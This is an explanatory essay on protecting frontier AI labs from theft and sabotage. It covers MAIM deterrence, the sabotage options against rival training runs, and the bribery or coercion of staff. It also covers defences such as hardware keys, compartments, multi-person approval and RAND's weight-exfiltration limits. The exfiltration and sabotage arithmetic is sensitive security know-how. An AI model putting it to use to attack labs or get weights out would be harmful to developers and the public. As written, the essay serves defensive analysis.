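The threat of destruction can still give a state some influence over how a rival runs its AI programme. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that such threats could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

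Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason that a state with far more capable AI than anyone else might dominate its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, and AI projects are fairly easy for them to sabotage. Their options range from spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs to attacks on power supplies and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to race ahead. The three believe that this already describes the situation between the great powers. To make it more stable, they recommend that states build data centres away from cities and make clear how they would escalate.

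The comparison with nuclear weapons has drawn the most direct criticism. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, in the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), stressed that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens a first strike to stop a rival from building something. A government can usually tell when a nuclear attack has happened, but it would have to guess when an AI project had become dangerous enough to bomb.

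Jason Ross Arnold developed that problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Satellites can detect a large data centre but not a better training method, which could bring a rival much closer to its goal without any new buildings. A state might then miss a real danger or attack a harmless project. Spies could find some of what satellites miss, but a rival that discovers them may conclude that an attack is coming.

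Critics also doubt that sabotage would work for long. If a company spreads a 12-month training run evenly over ten sites, loses one at the start and can move its work to the other nine, the run takes about 13 months and ten days. If one site held everything, destroying it would delay the run for as long as rebuilding took. Developers that expect strikes therefore have a reason to disperse or bury their machines. But dispersal makes training harder, and the largest runs still need so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

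Whether a threat to strike is credible depends on how much the strike would lower the rival's chance of a breakthrough. Suppose a state thinks its rival has a 50% chance of a breakthrough that would do the state 100 units of harm, and that a strike carries a 10% chance of a war that would do it 300. The expected harm from war is 30 units. If the strike lowers the rival's chance to 30%, it prevents only 20 units of expected harm, so the state shouldn't attack and the rival needn't believe the threat. If the strike lowers the chance to 10%, it prevents 40 units and the threat becomes credible.

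All these numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The Gulf strikes help us estimate only one of them. They show that drones can disable a data centre, but Iran was already at war, so the strikes provide very little evidence about whether a state at peace would risk starting a war to stop a training run.

I find the argument more convincing as a warning about attacks than as a plan for deterrence. A state that fears a rival's AI has a strong motive to damage it and a cheap way to do so. Thiergart and colleagues assume the same when they list, among the likely attackers, states that want to prevent rivals from getting such models. Deterrence requires much more, because the rival has to know which projects would provoke an attack, believe that stopping will keep it safe, and be able to prove that it has stopped.

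## Which defences make people and buildings harder to attack?

The most useful defence is to limit what any one person can hand over, because this works whether an attacker deceives, bribes or threatens them. Phishing-resistant login keys stop many deceptions at little cost. Background checks, guards and searches help against stronger attackers, but they slow research down, and some are hard on honest staff.

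Each defence changes at least one term in the formula for an attacker's expected net gain, pV − c − qL.

| Term | Defences that change it |
|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | Phishing-resistant login keys, approval by several people, delays, guards |
| Value of the prize (V) | Compartments, fewer people with access to weights, limits on how much data can leave |
| Outlay (c) | Anything that makes the attacker recruit more people or wait longer |
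| Chance of getting caught (q) | Access logs, searches for hidden devices, easy ways to report an approach |
| Penalty (L) | Prosecution |

Prosecution does little against a foreign intelligence service whose officers never enter the country. Detecting such a service still helps, mainly by lowering its chance of success, because a company that notices an attack can stop it.

### Login keys that nobody can read out over the phone

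A password is easy to phish because the employee knows it and can type it into the wrong website. A hardware login key is a small device that the employee plugs in or taps. At login, the website sends a random number, and the device signs it together with the site's address, using a secret that never leaves the device. A fake site has a different address, so any signature it collects won't work on the real one. The employee can't tell a caller the secret either, because the device never shows it.

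Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reported in August 2022 that attackers had sent its staff text messages linking to a fake login page. Three employees entered their passwords, but the attackers couldn't get in because each login also needed a hardware key.

At SL2, the security level meant to stop a lone professional attacker, RAND calls for anyone who can access the model weights, or the code that protects them, to use a hardware key. They must use the key each time they access either one, or at least use it again after a short interval, such as 60 seconds.

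The keys protect only the login. A caller might persuade a help desk to register a new key, so the help desk's checks have to be as strong as the key. Malicious software on an employee's computer can act after the employee has logged in. An employee who has been bribed or threatened can still use their key, so the keys greatly lower p for phishing but leave it unchanged for bribery and coercion.

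### Giving each person less to hand over

A compartment is a set of secrets that only named people may see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartments as the main defence for algorithmic insights and illustrate them with an invented company where one team has found a training recipe that saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Dr Chen, on another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data.

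| Security level for insights | What happens when Dr Chen asks |
|---|---|
| No compartments | A colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves it on her laptop |
| 2 | The recipe team's leader gives her a summary |
| 3 | A member of the recipe team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and a monitoring system raises an alert because it is the first transfer between the two teams |
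| 4 | Two people approve the transfer, her copy carries a marker that identifies her, and the two teams' files use separate encryption keys |
| 5 | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so administrators pass on her request, and the answer comes back on removable media under a two-person rule |

From level 2 upwards, an attacker who bribes Dr Chen gets a summary instead of the recipe. In the earlier invented example, a $100,000 bribe for a $5 million prize had an expected gain of $350,000. If compartments reduce the value of what the employee can deliver to $1 million, the same bribe has an expected loss of $650,000. An attacker who fears no penalty still has an expected gain, but it falls from $1.15 million to $150,000.

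Compartments reduce the number of people worth recruiting more than they reduce the value of the best recruit, because the recipe team still knows the whole recipe. The attacker has to find one of those few people, which is harder if the company hides who works on what.

RAND recommends restricting both people and data to protect model weights. At security level 3 (SL3), no more than 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output. No more than 50 may work with the weights directly, on an isolated network, and no more than 20 may make copies.

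RAND suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one researcher would need 167 years to take out a two-terabyte weights file, and 50 working together would need more than three years. But a thief may not need the whole file, since a compressed copy or part of a model could still be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. At a tenth of the size, one researcher would need nearly 17 years, but 50 would need only four months. RAND also suggests a much stricter limit, which would keep everyone's combined output for a year below 1% of the size of the weights. Fifty researchers using their full quotas would produce 30 times that much.

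At SL4 the limit is built into the hardware, for example by using low-bandwidth cables, so an administrator who gives in to a threat can't remove the limit with a few commands. It also hinders attackers who use software exploits, because they have to get the same large file out.

Some of RAND's experts thought output limits were extremely useful and did little harm to legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The experts also disagreed about whether the number of people with access at a company has to fall to the low tens. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, needs full access to the weights. Strict limits could therefore slow work on making models safer.

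### Approval by several people

If a company requires several people to approve each copy of its weights, an attacker has to get all of them to approve. Suppose each approver gives in to a threat with probability 0.3, and anyone who refuses reports the threat. The chance that two approvers both give in is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and for three it is 0.027. The chance that at least one reports the threat rises from 0.7 with one approver to 0.91 with two and 0.973 with three.

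The table applies these probabilities to a $100 million prize. As in the earlier example, each threat costs the attacker $20,000 and exposure brings a $5 million penalty.

| Approvers | Chance that all give in | Chance of exposure | Net gain | Net gain with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | $26.5m | $30.0m |
| 2 | 9% | 91% | $4.4m | $9.0m |
| 3 | 2.7% | 97.3% | −$2.2m | $2.6m |

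With three approvers, an attacker who fears the penalty expects to lose money. A state that doesn't mind exposure still expects a small gain, so approval rules alone may not deter it.

People who refuse may still not report the threat, especially if it was to their family. If only half of them report it, the chance of exposure with two approvers falls from 91% to 58%. An easy, confidential way to report threats makes approval rules much more effective.

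These figures also depend on each approver deciding independently, which they don't if they all obey the same manager. If there is a 10% chance that the attacker controls that manager, and the approvers would follow an order to approve, the attacker's chance of success with two approvers doubles to 18%. With three it is 12%, more than four times the independent figure. The third approver then adds little protection, and the manager becomes the best person for an attacker to threaten.

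Collusion has a similar effect. If the first approver to give in can persuade the second 80% of the time, the attacker succeeds 24% of the time instead of 9%. An approver who signs everything without reading it provides no protection, because the attacker needs to win over only the person making the request.

Who chooses the approvers also matters. If any two of ten people can approve a copy, there is an 85% chance that at least two of the ten would give in. The attacker still has to find them without alarming the other eight, but a dishonest employee may already know which colleagues are easy to persuade. A system that picks approvers at random from different teams removes that advantage.

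RAND's requirements address some of these problems. At SL3, nobody must be able to bypass the approval system, for instance with a command that forces a change through. At SL4, staff must have clear instructions for contacting an outside body, such as the FBI, about suspicious access that involves a senior official.

### Making threats less useful

A delay that the victim can't remove makes a threat less useful, as in the two foiled cryptocurrency robberies. At SL4, RAND asks for at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that several people have time to notice and block it. If a kidnapper faces a 5% chance each hour that somebody raises the alarm, his chance of avoiding this is 95% over one hour but only 29% over 24.

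The attacker has to know about the delay, or he may make the threat anyway. Some banks put up notices saying that staff can't open the safe. RAND wants companies at SL4 to keep important details of their weight security secret, but a company can do that and still announce that no single person can release its weights.

At SL5, RAND also rules out any backup method for recovering the keys that protect the weights, so there is no one running a recovery system for an attacker to threaten. But if the company loses a key, it permanently loses the data that key protects.

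Deniable encryption lets a victim appear to comply while keeping some data hidden. Willison (2010) describes Rubberhose, a disk encryption system developed by Julian Assange. Different keys reveal different parts of the disk, and nobody can prove that the owner has given up every key. The owner could hand over a key that opens some harmless letters and claim that the disk contains nothing else.

A coercer who understands deniable encryption can't know when the owner has revealed everything, so he may never stop, and an owner who has given up every key can't prove it. In theory, a victim who expects the violence to continue anyway won't talk, and a coercer who realises this has no reason to start. But a real coercer may be angry or may not believe the argument. Deniable encryption also does little for model weights, because it can only hide whether a secret exists, and everyone knows that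 OpenAI has weights.

Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues (2012), in *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*, tried to create a password that people could use but couldn't reveal. Users learn it by playing a computer game in which they press keys to intercept falling objects. The objects often follow the same hidden sequence, and players get better at it without knowing they have learned anything. To log in, a user plays again, and the system checks whether they do better on the trained sequence than on unfamiliar ones.

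Bojinov and colleagues tested the method on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Participants could still log in when tested again later, but they couldn't reconstruct the sequence or even recognise short pieces of it.

Nobody threatened the participants in these studies, so the results can't show whether fear would make someone play too badly to log in. More seriously, an attacker who can't extract the password can still force its owner to use it, so the method helps most where the attacker can't accompany the owner, such as at a guarded entrance. It also can't protect anything the victim consciously knows, such as how a new training method works.

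### What RAND asks for at its highest levels

SL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, SL4 most ordinary state operations, and SL5 most of the top-priority operations of the leading states. The table lists some of the requirements for people and buildings from RAND's study of model weights and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study of insights.

| Level | People | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
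| SL3 | Background checks for all staff, screening every six months for those with access to weights, spot checks on how people handle secrets | At least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints before the servers, frequent sweeps for intruders, monthly sweeps for hidden devices |
| SL4 | Monitoring for insider threats, reporting of relationships that could lead to coercion, limits on foreign travel, searches on leaving secure areas | No phones near the servers, no entry for one or two people without further approval, soundproof and radio-shielded rooms |
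| SL5 | Government clearance or an equivalent, no unsupervised access to the weights, no remote work on insights, possibly living on site | Several armed guards at all times, weekly inspections of equipment, networks cut off from the outside world |

RAND recommends personal protection only at SL5, where all senior officials and everyone who handles sensitive material would get physical protection, such as security guards, and help from counterintelligence specialists. Yet RAND gives a crime syndicate a 60–80% chance of success with extortion, and a company at SL3 is supposed to withstand syndicates. Without personal protection, that company has to rely on limiting what a threatened employee can deliver, which may protect the weights but does much less to protect the employee.

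Monthly sweeps for hidden devices also leave large gaps. A recorder left in a room for two days, about as long as the one in OpenAI's conference room, has only about a 7% chance of being there on the day of a monthly sweep. Weekly sweeps raise the chance to 29%. Keeping unauthorised people out of the room would help more, unless the attacker has permission to enter.

Protecting a model from destruction can conflict with protecting it from theft. Suppose a company keeps copies at three sites, and each site independently has a 10% chance of theft and a 10% chance of destruction. The chance of losing every copy is 0.1%, but the chance that somebody steals at least one is 27%. RAND recommends that companies keep the weights in a small number of places, partly because each copy needs the same protection.

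RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, all of them fail 25% of the time at SL3, 6% at SL4 and 0.4% at SL5. As with approvers, these figures are too low if the layers share a weakness, such as one administrator who can switch several of them off.

The higher security levels are expensive and reduce productivity. RAND calls for a security team of about 100 people at SL4 and expects companies to give up much more convenience and productivity than at SL3. In 2024 it considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected that companies would need government help to reach it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think protecting insights hurts productivity more than protecting weights does, because it means restricting conversations, travel and everyday work. AI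 researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, but at the top level nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

Neither study estimates how much research would slow down. Experts in the second study mostly agreed that the strictest measures were costly but disagreed about whether the security was worth it. That depends on how much harm a theft would do. If a company has a six-month lead over its rivals that a theft would wipe out, controls that cut the yearly chance of theft from 30% to 10% save it an average of 1.2 months of lead a year. If those controls also slow research by 10%, the company loses the same 1.2 months and gains nothing overall. Stricter controls could still be worthwhile for everyone else, because this calculation leaves out the harm that thieves could do with the model.

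### What developers do in practice

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that employees had warned senior leaders and the board about weak security, in some cases before ChatGPT's release in 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, carried in AsiaOne, 2026). Some employees came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

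One of the employees' complaints was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Its complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search the repository quickly. OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main one doesn't contain model weights. If the employees' account is accurate, the arrangement fell short of the need-to-know sharing that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend at level 2.

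OpenAI has since put more people on security. One of Reuters' sources said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August 2026 to improve its security infrastructure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's own account, that 25% of its product engineers took part in a "sprint" to find and fix weaknesses. The two accounts may describe the same effort, but a sprint sounds more temporary than a reassignment. OpenAI also plans to more than quadruple what it pays outsiders who report critical flaws.

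In November, OpenAI announced another sprint, in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defences. This makes sense now that AI has made exploits cheaper. But better software wouldn't stop someone from hiding a recorder in a meeting room, and OpenAI found one there weeks after the August effort began.

Developers are also trying to make their staff and offices harder to attack. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the National Security Agency sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building where its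 superintelligence team works.

Anthropic's stock-market filing warns about applicants with false identities and says that states or competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. Former intelligence officers should be good at spotting such attempts, but their experience doesn't by itself reduce what a coerced employee can hand over. Outsiders can't tell from a company's job titles and turnstiles which of RAND's security levels it has reached.

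In the safety frameworks they published in 2025, developers did not promise full protection against states. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which it began applying in May 2025, was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees. It did not cover states that specifically target the company, or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. Google DeepMind's framework used RAND's security levels and recommended SL2 for most of the dangerous capabilities it tracked, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for those that could automate it. OpenAI listed security practices in its framework but did not promise to stop particular attackers.

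Developers revise these documents often, so the 2025 versions may not match their current promises. Anthropic's 2025 promises excluded one of the most worrying possibilities, that a state recruits or threatens someone who already has access to the weights.

### Objections to watching staff

Surveillance can damage the trust that security depends on. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. A company needs those people to speak up, and they may not if they see the security team as an enemy. Openness also helps AI companies recruit, according to EconoTimes' summary of the Reuters story.

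Monitoring software also produces many false alarms. If two of a company's 2,000 employees were spies and the software wrongly flagged 1% of honest staff each month, investigators would have to look into about 20 innocent people a month to find two spies at most. Some of the 20 would probably learn that their employer had suspected them.

The level 4 monitoring that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe is very intrusive. It combines building-entry logs with data on employees' travel, meetings and the content of their messages. Staff with access to the most sensitive insights must also report relationships that could expose them to coercion. These files would be extremely useful to a blackmailer. RAND describes a breach of similar files at the US Office of Personnel Management, where hackers based in China got in with a login stolen from a subcontractor. The breach affected tens of millions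 of background-check records.

Security rules can also make it harder for employees to criticise their company. *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after they accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety. Whether or not the company was right, employees who see colleagues fired in such a dispute may hesitate to report a problem.

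An insider with legitimate access may leave no trace except what monitoring records. That is a good reason to record who opens sensitive files and how much data they move, but a much weaker reason to read everyone's messages. RAND recommends telling staff that the company monitors their use of the weights, which can deter theft without secret surveillance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask for whistleblower protection at level 2, well before the most intrusive measures, so a company that adopted those measures without the protection would not be following their recommended order.

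### Suspicion of foreign-born researchers

At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues restrict some insights to people cleared by a single country, such as cleared "US persons", a category that includes permanent residents as well as citizens. Foreign staff would not normally get access, which could exclude many of the people who do the research. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had first degrees from China, compared with 37% from the US.

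Broad suspicion can drive researchers away, which can give a rival their knowledge without any spying. From 2018 to 2022, the US Department of Justice ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which it also prosecuted academics over undisclosed links to China. Several of those cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. Around the time the campaign ended, the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the US, and 61% said they had thought about leaving the country.

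Foreign birth is a poor way to identify spies. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 400 of them born abroad, and five of the 1,000 are spies, four of them born abroad. Foreign birth would be only about twice as common among the spies as among everyone else, and treating all 400 as suspects would mean suspecting 396 innocent people and still missing one spy. The best argument for treating some foreign-born staff differently is that governments do threaten people's relatives at home, and an employer that ignores this leaves those employees to face the threat alone.

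A clearance rule would also have let in Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes, who are among RAND's examples and were two of the worst spies in American history. Both were American citizens with security clearances. Hanssen, an FBI agent, said he spied for money, while Montes spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence because she opposed American policy in Central America. Requiring approval from several people and limiting output would restrict what someone like Hanssen could take, and would work equally well when a researcher's parents are under threat abroad. Companies can apply these controls to everyone and offer extra help, such as confidential advice and emergency support, to staff whose families are at risk.
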